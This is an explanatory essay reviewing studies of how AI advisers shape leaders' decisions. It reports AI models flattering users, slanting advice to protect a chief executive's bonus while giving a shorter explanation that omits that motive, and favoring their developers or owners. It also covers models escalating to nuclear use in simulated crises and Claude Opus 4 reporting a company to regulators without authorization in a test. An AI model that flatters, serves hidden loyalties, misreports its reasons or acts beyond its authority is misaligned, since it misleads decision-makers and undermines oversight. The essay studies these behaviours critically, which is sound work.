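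The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and about 62 percent of the arguments it raised did. In all 30 tasks, it agreed with participants more than it disagreed and flattered them more than it criticized them.

Talking to the chatbot made people's choices less extreme. Participants who were leaning toward a higher number chose 0.11 standard deviations lower than similar people who had no conversation, and those leaning toward a lower number chose 0.10 higher. This narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the gap of about 1.03 without AI. The groups moved closer in 25 of the 30 tasks. The chatbot seemed to push people further apart in only one task, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee.

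Moving away from a first impression helps only if the impression was wrong. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, so it usually moved them in the right direction. This is probably because people have already thought of the arguments for the side they lean toward. An argument for the other side is more often new to them, and can outweigh several they already knew.

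In the more sycophantic condition, the researchers added one sentence to the chatbot's instructions, telling it to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. This made it 59 percentage points more likely to raise a supporting argument, and the effect on choices almost disappeared. The two groups were only 0.03 standard deviations closer together than without AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The extra flattery removed most of the benefit of consulting the chatbot, though it didn't make people more extreme than they would have been alone. The more sycophantic chatbot also made people more certain of their answers than the ordinary one did, while apparently improving their accuracy less. A leader who chose the chatbot that made him feel more confident would therefore probably get less accurate answers.

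Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the results. About 85 percent correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82 percent thought it would push people further toward the choice they initially favored. Only six predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would make people's choices more similar and that more sycophancy would weaken this effect. Experts in economics and computer science were about equally wrong, so even confident opinions about how AI advice affects people are unreliable without an experiment.

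### Personal conflicts and share prices

Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported more worrying results in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science in March 2026 and summarized in United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*. The researchers gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, people who talked to a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

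Participants rated the sycophantic AI as better and more trustworthy, and said they were more likely to use it again. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful. Someone estimating a tax bill wants the right number, while someone who has just quarreled with a friend may mainly want to hear that the friend was wrong. A chief executive asking whether to dismiss a critic is probably more like the person who quarreled with a friend.

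The 51 percent figure doesn't show how much more AI flatters than people do. The researchers chose posts in which the forum had condemned the poster, so the forum's rate of siding with posters had to be zero. Reddit commenters also tend to be argumentative, and a friend hearing the same story might be as forgiving as the AI. These criticisms don't affect the two experiments.

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Some then discussed their forecasts with other participants, while the rest consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their old ones. Talking to peers made people more cautious and more accurate.

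The researchers suggest that ChatGPT extended past trends into the future and sounded authoritative, while people in a group restrained each other. But every participant was forecasting Nvidia's share price, and a large enough rise would have made the optimists more accurate than the cautious groups. The increase in confidence is stronger evidence than the loss of accuracy, because it doesn't depend on what the share price did next. The experiment also used a version of ChatGPT from 2025 or earlier, without the specialized research tools that forecasting systems now add to a model.

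### How a truthful flatterer misleads

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to show that flattery remains a problem even if an AI adviser never says anything false. The user in the model revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In each round the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one.

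Suppose a product is unsafe, and each test has a 60 percent chance of showing this. If a chief executive asks whether the product is safe, a neutral adviser who picks one result at random will report a reassuring one 40 percent of the time. Now suppose the executive says the product seems safe, and the adviser is a flatterer who reports only real results but picks a reassuring one whenever possible. With two results to choose from, the flatterer will find a reassuring one 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²). With ten, the flatterer will find one 99.4 percent of the time (1 − 0.6¹⁰). An AI model with access to a large company's records would almost always have something true and comforting to report.

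An executive who takes these results to be typical will multiply the odds that the product is safe by 1.5 for each reassuring result. If he starts at 50 percent, he will be 99 percent sure after seeing twelve more reassuring results than worrying ones (1.5¹² is about 130). As he becomes more confident, he voices the same opinion more often, and the flatterer supports it more often.

Chandra and colleagues also modeled users who know that the chatbot may be flattering them and try to estimate how much. These users became convinced of something false much less often than users who didn't suspect flattery, but still more often than users of a neutral chatbot. For them, a flattering chatbot that told only the truth was more dangerous than one that also made things up, probably because it is harder to notice that facts have been selected than that they have been invented.

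United Nations University's article describes this spiral as "structurally guaranteed", which overstates the result. In the simulations, sycophancy made false certainty more common, but many users still reached the truth. The simulated users also heard only from the chatbot, for up to 100 rounds, and could not ask how it chose the evidence. A real executive could ask how many tests there were and how many the product failed, and an adviser who answered truthfully would find it much harder to mislead them.

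### A donation that advice did not change

In the most recent experiment, advice had no detectable effect on how much people chose to donate. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

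ChatGPT wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and gave more facts and reasons. It affirmed the person's plan in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the human advisers. People found ChatGPT more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but they donated about the same amount with either kind of adviser.

The researchers also asked the AI directly how much to donate, and in all 20 attempts it gave the whole £97 to charity. But when it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as human advisers suggested. It had apparently adapted to the person it was talking to. A company that tests an AI adviser with neutral questions may therefore learn little about what it will recommend to a chief executive who has already announced a preference.

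The experiment was too small to rule out an important effect. Its results are consistent with the AI having no effect on donations, but also with it reducing them by as much as £10, about a third of what people gave without advice.

### Why the results differ

| Decision | AI's sycophancy | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 economic tasks | Ordinary | No advice | Weaker first leanings, smaller errors |
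| 30 economic tasks | Increased | No advice | Almost no change in choices |
| Conflicts between people | Increased | An AI designed not to flatter | Less willingness to make amends |
| Nvidia's share price | Ordinary | Discussion with peers | More optimism and larger errors |
| Donation from a £97 prize | Ordinary | A human adviser, or no advice | No detectable difference |

Most of these results can be true together. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with one designed not to flatter, so the experiments can't show whether people would have behaved better with no AI at all. A flattering adviser can be worse than an honest one but still better than none. In the Nvidia study, the alternative to AI was a group of well-informed peers, which is a higher standard of comparison than thinking alone.

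The studies also measured different things. Telling a researcher that you don't intend to apologize is free, whereas giving away part of a prize costs money. People may also cling to their first opinion more when the question is about their own conduct. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm when a decision touches someone's identity or pride.

Finally, the experiments covered single conversations or a few short ones, while Chandra and colleagues simulated up to 100 rounds on one question. An AI adviser that raises a few new objections in the first three minutes may run out of them within weeks, but it can keep agreeing indefinitely. The experiments were too short to test whether this happens.

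### What great power would change

Almost none of the participants held great power. Even the managers who forecast Nvidia's share price could not influence it, and their reputations did not depend on it. Applying the results to a head of government or the founder of an AI company therefore involves a lot of guesswork.

Power would probably make people less responsive to AI advice, since experiments suggest it makes them listen less to human advisers. This would weaken the effect of both flattery and good arguments. Power also gives a leader more influence over the adviser. One added sentence roughly doubled the bias of Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot, and staff who know their boss dislikes being contradicted could easily add a similar one.

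The choice of model matters too. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on 30 business scenarios. When a manager's instructions rested on a flawed assumption, some models challenged it and others went along with it. A leader who tries several models and keeps the most agreeable one may not realize they have selected a model that goes along with their flawed assumptions.

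On the other hand, leaders might benefit more than ordinary people from a mildly sycophantic AI. About 38 percent of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised went against the participant's leaning. Someone with candid friends may already hear more objections than that, but a ruler whose ministers fear him may hear almost none, so even a flattering chatbot could be his most critical adviser.

A leader's mistakes would also do more harm than those of participants, who lost a few dollars when they followed bad advice, and most of that harm would fall on other people. Researchers could learn more by giving executives an AI adviser for a random selection of real decisions, then checking a year later which of those decisions they had reversed and which had failed to meet their original aims.

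### AI in simulated military crises

Most experiments on AI in military crises have let AI models make the decisions, so they show what a model might recommend but not whether a commander would accept it. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had five models play the governments of eight invented countries. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

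Newer models have not been more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to give in, even when losing badly. They may have treated the crisis as a game to win because no real city was at risk, and a different scenario might have produced more caution. Even so, a president who asked such a model for options could receive a list that barely included backing down.

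In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts respond in teams to a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and then had versions of GPT simulate the same teams. The models' overall choices resembled the experts', but the models could be more aggressive and differed from the experts on many individual actions.

The simulated discussions also contained surprisingly little disagreement. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the team did. A leader who asked one model to play a whole cabinet, hoping for a range of opinions, might therefore get the same opinion from every member. Newer models may play such roles better than these older ones did, but the leader would still need to check that any disagreement was real.

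### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the person in charge less likely to reject a bad recommendation before it does harm. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that usually alerted them to problems but occasionally missed one. These students noticed the problems the computer missed 59 percent of the time, while students without a computer noticed the same problems 97 percent of the time. Some students also followed wrong recommendations that the other instruments clearly contradicted.

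In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI or a human. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this overtrust leveled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers more prone to automation bias if it familiarizes them with AI but not with the ways it fails.

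Trained military crews can make the same mistake as the participants in both experiments, who were not officers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had misidentified the aircraft as missiles. A Pentagon review found that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

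Too little trust in a machine can be just as deadly as too much. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members, who expected an attack, reported that it was descending. Officers therefore have to know when the machine is likely to be wrong and when they are, because being more skeptical of machines isn't enough to protect them.

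Checking a machine's output is especially hard under time pressure. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked as a target, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Israel's military disputes this account and says its analysts examine each target independently. Careful and hurried reviewers can both satisfy a rule that a human must approve every strike, but hurried reviewers let more errors through. If a system is wrong 10 percent of the time and a careful reviewer catches 80 percent of its errors, about 2 percent of the approved recommendations will be wrong. If a hurried reviewer catches only 10 percent of the errors, about 9 percent will be wrong.

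Officers and executives can reduce automation bias by writing down their own judgment before they see the AI's, just as a committee can collect its members' opinions before discussion. But they should leave that judgment out of their question to the AI. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment told the chatbot which way they were leaning, which gave it a position to favor. United Nations University suggests asking the same question twice, once neutrally and once with an obvious bias. If the second answer moves toward the bias, the model is responding to what the leader seems to want.

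## Whose interests an AI adviser serves

The chatbots flattered people who had told them what they wanted. An AI adviser can also favor someone who has said nothing to it. If it is instructed that it works for the chief executive, it may protect that person's interests. Its developer may have trained it, deliberately or by accident, to defend the developer. The law of the developer's country may also restrict what it says about that country's government.

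### An adviser that reports to the chief executive

*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether an AI model's advice depends on whom it reports to. Eight models, each from a different developer, acted as financial advisers to an invented maker of cleaning chemicals. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the company's operating income for the year reached $9.8 million. The company was heading for $9.84 million in half of the trials, enough for the bonus, and $9.77 million in the other half, $30,000 short.

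The models recommended how much to spend on a research program that cost $75,000 a quarter, or on an $80,000 marketing campaign. There were reasonable arguments for and against each, but cutting either would raise this year's income enough to secure the bonus. Every model was instructed to be objective and to consider long-term value. The instructions differed only in two sentences, which stated that the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and that it was independent of the other two. The request also named the person or group who would receive the advice.

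Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the bonus was at stake than when it was safe. The increase was 3.5 points for models that reported to the board and 4.3 for those that reported to the auditor. Because a company about to miss a target may have good reason to save money, whoever benefits, So and Imas treat the auditor's figure as a baseline. They attribute only the remaining 3.8 points to the model's relationship with the chief executive.

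Some trials used the purchase of a $75,000 mixing machine as a placebo. Accountants record a machine as an asset, so postponing the purchase would not have raised this year's operating income. In these trials the bonus made no detectable difference, whoever the model reported to. The models therefore cut more only when cutting would help to reach a target, not whenever a target was near.

Some recommendations were to spend $45,000 on research instead of $75,000, which would free exactly the $30,000 needed for the bonus. When the bonus was at stake, 30 of 320 recommendations to the chief executive were for $45,000, compared with 13 of 320 to the auditor. None were for that amount when the bonus was safe.

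One model calculated in its reasoning that canceling the research program would earn the chief executive his bonus, and wrote that the bonus "should not be the primary driver". It then recommended canceling the program, and its explanation to him mentioned only the program's risks and better short-term returns elsewhere. Because the explanation was much shorter than the reasoning, So and Imas don't claim that the model was hiding its motive. But a director who read only the explanation would have seen an ordinary business case.

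### How strong the evidence is

The main difference of 3.8 points could plausibly be due to chance. If the reporting relationship had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear in the predicted direction 6.5 percent of the time (p = 0.065), and in either direction about 13 percent of the time.

In a more convincing follow-up test, four models reported to the chief executive, and the bonus went either to him or to another executive. Putting the bonus at stake increased the recommended cuts by 12.2 points when it was the chief executive's and by 4.2 points when it was the other executive's. The increase was larger for the chief executive's bonus in all four models.

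A third version of this test makes the result harder to interpret. Nobody received a bonus, but the company would miss the earnings forecast it had given shareholders. The recommended cuts rose by 13.6 points, slightly more than for the supervisor's bonus. The models may have treated the chief executive's target as the company's goal and a colleague's bonus as a private matter. That would still distort the advice, but it looks more like a mistake about the company's goals than personal loyalty.

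So and Imas also ran trials that stated how much future value the company would lose by canceling the research. The gap between reporting to the chief executive and reporting to the auditor widened to 7.8 points, but mainly because models that reported to the auditor cut less when the bonus was at stake. Models that reported to the chief executive cut only 0.9 points more. These figures exclude DeepSeek R1, which So and Imas dropped after seeing that its results were strongly in the opposite direction. Including it reduces the gap to 4.2 points.

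In the main experiment, five of the eight models cut significantly more under the chief executive when his bonus was at stake, by 9.5 to 18.8 points. OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. (Imas works at Google DeepMind, but the data from the main experiment are public.) None of the eight was among the strongest models of 2026. Newer models might be influenced less, or they might write more persuasive excuses.

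The study also didn't compare the AI with human advisers. A finance director whose career depends on the chief executive might cut far more than 8 points to protect his bonus. The results therefore show that an AI adviser isn't automatically neutral, but they don't show that it is less neutral than the person it might replace.

### Which instructions helped

So and Imas tried to remove the effect by adding a short passage to the instructions of models that reported to the chief executive. The table shows the results for the four models they could compare.

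| Added instruction | Extra cuts when the bonus is at stake (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.7 |
| An outside auditor will review the recommendation | 11.1 |
| Consider all stakeholders, not only your supervisor | 10.3 |
| First identify any conflicts of interest | 7.3 |
| The bonus is a conflict of interest and must not influence you | 1.9 |

Only the last instruction clearly worked. The other differences could easily be due to chance. Changes to the models may also have affected the figures, because So and Imas collected some of the data they compared months apart.

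Someone has to know about a conflict of interest to write an instruction this specific. That is easy when the conflict is a bonus recorded in a pay document, but harder when a founder personally approved the project that is now failing or dislikes the engineer who proposed the alternative. The founder probably knows about these conflicts better than anyone, but also has the most to gain from leaving them out of the instruction.

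### Developers and owners

In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's new model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025) asked it for a one-word answer to whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Another user saw it search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok compared the arguments at length.

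Willison found no instruction in Grok's system prompt to consult Musk's views. His best guess was that Grok had information about who owned xAI, and that its reasoning often led it to check the owner's opinion when it was asked for its own. xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later and added an instruction to rely on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), xAI said the behavior was not its desired policy and that it was also working on a fix to the model itself. If xAI's and Willison's explanation is right, an owner's opinions can shape a model's answers without the owner asking for it.

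In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models comment more leniently on the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 news stories, each reflecting badly on one of the companies, and asked for comments in 25 ways. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI commented more leniently on their own makers, even after allowing for how lenient each model's comments were in general and how bad each story was. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such favoritism. On a five-point scale, the advantage was equivalent to about 0.6 points for xAI's models and 0.14 for OpenAI's.

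One of the stories was about Grok searching for Musk's opinions. When asked how the user should respond to the story, a later version, Grok 4.3, answered "No changes needed" and called the behavior "a transient reasoning quirk". This answer is defensible, and most of the favoritism would be just as hard to spot in a single conversation. Finke and Casper could detect it only by comparing thousands of responses.

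The researchers could not tell what caused the favoritism. A company might train its model to protect the company's reputation, or might produce the same result by accident, for example by training the model on documents its employees wrote. The newest model from each of the four companies showed the least favoritism. The companies may have reduced the problem, or newer models may be better at recognizing a test.

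*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in investment advice. When a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic than if it was a competitor. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. OpenAI's models showed no bias on this question, and Google's Gemini gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google. However, the researchers designed most of their tests while trying them on Claude, so the tests were more likely to find Claude's faults than those of other models.

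These biases are mostly small, but they matter for the leaders of frontier AI companies, who have good reason to use their own models. A board that asks the company's model whether to delay a launch may get an answer that favors the company's view of itself. A government has a similar problem if it buys its AI adviser from a company it regulates.

### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

China requires companies to keep their generative AI services from producing content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to nine models. According to a summary in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a study by the think tank CEIAS, the Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60 percent of the time, compared with at most 3 percent for the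 Western ones. The Chinese models also gave shorter and more inaccurate answers. Pan and Xu found smaller gaps between the Chinese and Western models on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology can't fully explain the pattern.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the cities and the name of the government. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China and 24 percent of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. Kimi, for example, offered a detailed plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese.

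The models refused most often when a request would help people organize, even to support the government. They also refused 42 percent of requests that only criticized the government. Earlier research found that China's censors tolerated a lot of criticism while suppressing attempts to organize, and rulers can learn from criticism which policies are failing. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that a model that blocks both gives the regime a "less informative" filter. Most models could tell criticism from organizing when asked to classify the requests instead. Developers may block both because a company risks more by allowing too much than by allowing too little.

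The study doesn't show that Chinese law caused the refusals. American models also refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy, so some of the caution has other sources.

The effect on Chinese officials depends on which models they use. China's rules exempt a ministry's internal systems, but if the restrictions are in a model's weights, every copy will have them until someone retrains it. If an official asks such a model why people in a province are angry and it refuses to answer, the official at least learns that information is missing. An evasive or inaccurate answer is more dangerous because the official may believe it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the models evaded political requests without openly refusing 23 percent of the time in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. These requests came from imaginary citizens, though, and a model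 might answer an official differently.

The language in which a question is asked can also change the answer. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. Chinese officials would presumably ask in Chinese and so get the more slanted answers.

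Leaders elsewhere can't fully avoid the problem by choosing a Western model. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. This can happen because state-coordinated media enter the training data, which lets a government influence models it doesn't regulate (Waight, 2026).

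The US government has its own political requirements for AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". A company that wants a federal contract has to consider what the administration will regard as neutral.

### Whom an adviser should answer to

Most leaders would probably prefer an AI adviser that answers only to them. In So and Imas's experiment, having the adviser report to the board instead cut the effect of the chief executive's bonus by more than half. But the directors had nothing to gain from the decision. If their pay had depended on this year's income, an adviser that reported to them might have protected it just as readily, though So and Imas didn't test this.

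The board could write the adviser's instructions while the chief executive continued to use it privately. The adviser could then name his conflicts of interest, which is the only remedy that clearly worked. He could no longer instruct it to agree with him, but his critics would have more reason to believe its advice. Suppose that half of all proposed cuts are good for the company. If a neutral adviser endorses 80 percent of the good cuts and 20 percent of the bad ones, a cut it endorses has an 80 percent chance of being good. If a loyal adviser endorses 90 percent of the good cuts and 60 percent of the bad ones, the chance is only 60 percent. The loyal adviser approves more of what the chief executive wants, but its approval is much less useful for persuading anyone else.

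A chief executive who suspects he has made a serious mistake should be able to ask his AI adviser how bad it is before he tells anyone. If the board could read every conversation, he might stop asking, or use a private chatbot with no safeguards. Some heads of government shut out their own officials because of the same trade-off. A reasonable compromise would be to keep his exploratory conversations private but have the board put its own question to the adviser before any major decision, such as releasing a new model. Otherwise he could keep rephrasing the question in private until he got the answer he wanted.

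An adviser could also answer to the chief executive, the board and a safety committee at once. When So and Imas told models to consider all stakeholders, it made little difference. They didn't test an adviser with several supervisors, but their result suggests that divided loyalty may not produce balanced advice. The adviser might also write something vague enough to satisfy everyone. Giving each of the three a separate adviser and the same documents is probably better. If the chief executive's adviser recommends canceling a safety program and the board's adviser doesn't, the directors know what to ask about. The chief executive loses some speed and some control over how the choice is presented, but should still be able to act first and explain later in an emergency.

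Separate advisers are much less useful if they all run on the same model, because any bias from its developer or its government will appear in all their answers. Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers use systems from more than one company, and boards could do the same. But a model can be free of one bias and have another. Alibaba's models showed no favoritism toward Alibaba, but one was among the five that cut more to protect the chief executive's bonus, and another was in the group that refused most requests set in China. An AI company would also be reluctant to show its secrets to a competitor's model. It could run a model with published weights on its own computers, though that model might be a weaker adviser.

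Boards can test an AI adviser before relying on it. So and Imas suggest giving it the same task several times and changing only whether its supervisor has something to gain. If the recommendation changes, the directors shouldn't treat it as independent. The effects in their experiment averaged only a few percentage points, so a board might need hundreds of trials to detect one. That many trials are practical with an AI model but not with a finance director, who would remember the earlier trials and whom she works for.

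## What is lost when AI replaces people who could object

A finance director who thinks the chief executive is making a serious mistake can refuse to sign the accounts, spend three months on a job that needs three weeks, resign, or tell a regulator or a journalist what she knows. She can do all of this without instructions or formal power over him. If an AI model takes over her work, it will be easier to test than she was, but the company may lose a check that was never written into its charter.

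### Two warnings and an obstruction

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, could not order or forbid a counterattack. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. In fact, the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov later admitted that he hadn't been sure, and Soviet leaders might have held back anyway, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war. But a system that forwarded every alarm would have passed on the false report that he stopped.

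In early April 2003, China's health minister said that Beijing had only 12 cases of SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, knew from colleagues that one military hospital alone had admitted 60 patients. He wrote to two television stations, which didn't use his letter, and then to foreign reporters. Time magazine published his account on April 8. Twelve days later the government dismissed the minister and Beijing's mayor, and raised the city's count from 37 to 339. The World Health Organization was also pressing for better figures, so Jiang's account probably wasn't the only cause of the government's reversal.

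Staff can also protect a mistake. Around 1900 an American naval lieutenant, William Sims, sent Washington reports on a British method of keeping a ship's guns on target as the ship rolled. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the navy's existing equipment, ignored him at first, then tried the method on dry land and declared it impossible. Sims finally wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home in 1902 to take charge of target practice. According to the historian Elting Morison, five American ships fired at an old hulk for 25 minutes in 1899 and hit it twice. Six years later one gunner made 15 hits in one minute at the same range.

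Resistance from staff slows down good changes as well as bad ones, and outsiders can't always tell which is happening, as when OpenAI's employees forced the return of their chief executive in 2023. Resisting can also harm the people who do it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that at least 87 percent of the whistleblowers apparently acted for moral reasons, 43 to 57 percent damaged their careers, and only 13 percent stayed anonymous. They tended to turn to more independent, outside bodies over time. A study of known whistleblowers leaves out people who noticed a mistake and kept quiet, and there are probably far more of them.

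### Fewer people to persuade

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. 80,000 Hours points out that the leaders of such undertakings have to convince many people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. The argument that AI removes this check has four premises:

1. Leaders need many people's work to carry out a large project.
2. Some of those people will notice when a decision is failing, and can refuse to help or warn someone.
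3. AI can do more and more of their work.
4. AI models obey whoever controls them more reliably than people do.

If all four are true, a leader with an AI workforce can persist in a mistake that human employees would have stopped or exposed. Suppose each person who knows about a serious mistake has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing it. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one exposes it is 99.4 percent (1 − 0.95^100). If 10 know, it is 40 percent, and if 3 know, it is 14 percent.

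AI already writes much of the code at frontier companies. Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, up from less than 5 percent before the company previewed its coding tool, Claude Code. At Google, AI generated 75 percent of new code as of April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

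AI is beginning to take over research as well. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share had been below 1 percent in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it entirely alone. Claude also did the rating, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

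Few people see what these AI workers do. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week, and staff review about 50 of them. Faster work also leaves less time to object. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the method. Outsiders can't easily check it because Anthropic redacted most of the main evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

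A company whose AI writes 80 percent of its code hasn't lost 80 percent of the people who could object. Google's engineers, for example, still have to approve what its AI writes. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that code review became a bottleneck after firms adopted AI agents. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often. Reviewers who send work back are still exercising judgment, but they also slow the company down, so its leaders have a strong reason to automate review next.

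### What leaders still depend on

A leader who needs fewer employees depends more on other people, such as suppliers and customers. A frontier AI company can't operate without chipmakers, data centers and electricity, and its customers can leave. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that when an organization relies on AI, its supplier can object where a subordinate once might have. The employees who remain may also become more powerful, since each is harder to replace.

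Most of these people are badly placed to catch errors. A chipmaker filling a company's order can't tell that the company skipped a safety test. Customers quickly notice when a chatbot flatters them, but they don't see failures in internal testing. They can punish a company once a mistake is public, whereas an engineer can object before it happens. A frontier company that runs its own models also has no outside supplier of AI labor that could refuse.

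### Models that refuse or report wrongdoing

The models themselves might object. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how the model should behave, notes that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to refuse to help them, as a soldier or an official might. A model's refusal could be a stronger check than a person's, because a leader can replace an engineer who refuses, but if a model reliably refuses a task, every copy of it will refuse.

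Some models have gone further than refusing. In safety tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 found evidence, invented for the test, that a drug company was falsifying its trial data. The model had email access and instructions to act boldly, and it reported the company to regulators. If a real company were hiding a danger this way, a model that reported it could save lives.

But a model often sees only a few documents and can't ask a colleague whether there is an innocent explanation for apparent wrongdoing. Even a very low rate of false alarms would produce many of them. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. If one in a million had led to a mistaken report, the authorities would have received over a thousand that month, and would soon have treated them like the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. The constitution therefore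 rules out unauthorized reports to outsiders by Claude, at least for now.

Deciding what a model should report is also hard. A model that reported only crimes would miss dangers that break no law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company releasing a model without following its own safety policy. But a model that reported anything risky would raise many more false alarms.

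The developer's control over training is a more basic limit on AI refusal. A chief executive can't retrain an engineer who refuses, but his company can retrain a model or use a version that never learned to refuse. AI refusal is therefore weakest as a check inside frontier AI companies. Its supporters can reply that retraining takes time and that some employees would have to know about it. If the company has published how its models should behave, a secret change also gives those employees something specific to expose. This reply holds only as long as people are still involved in retraining.

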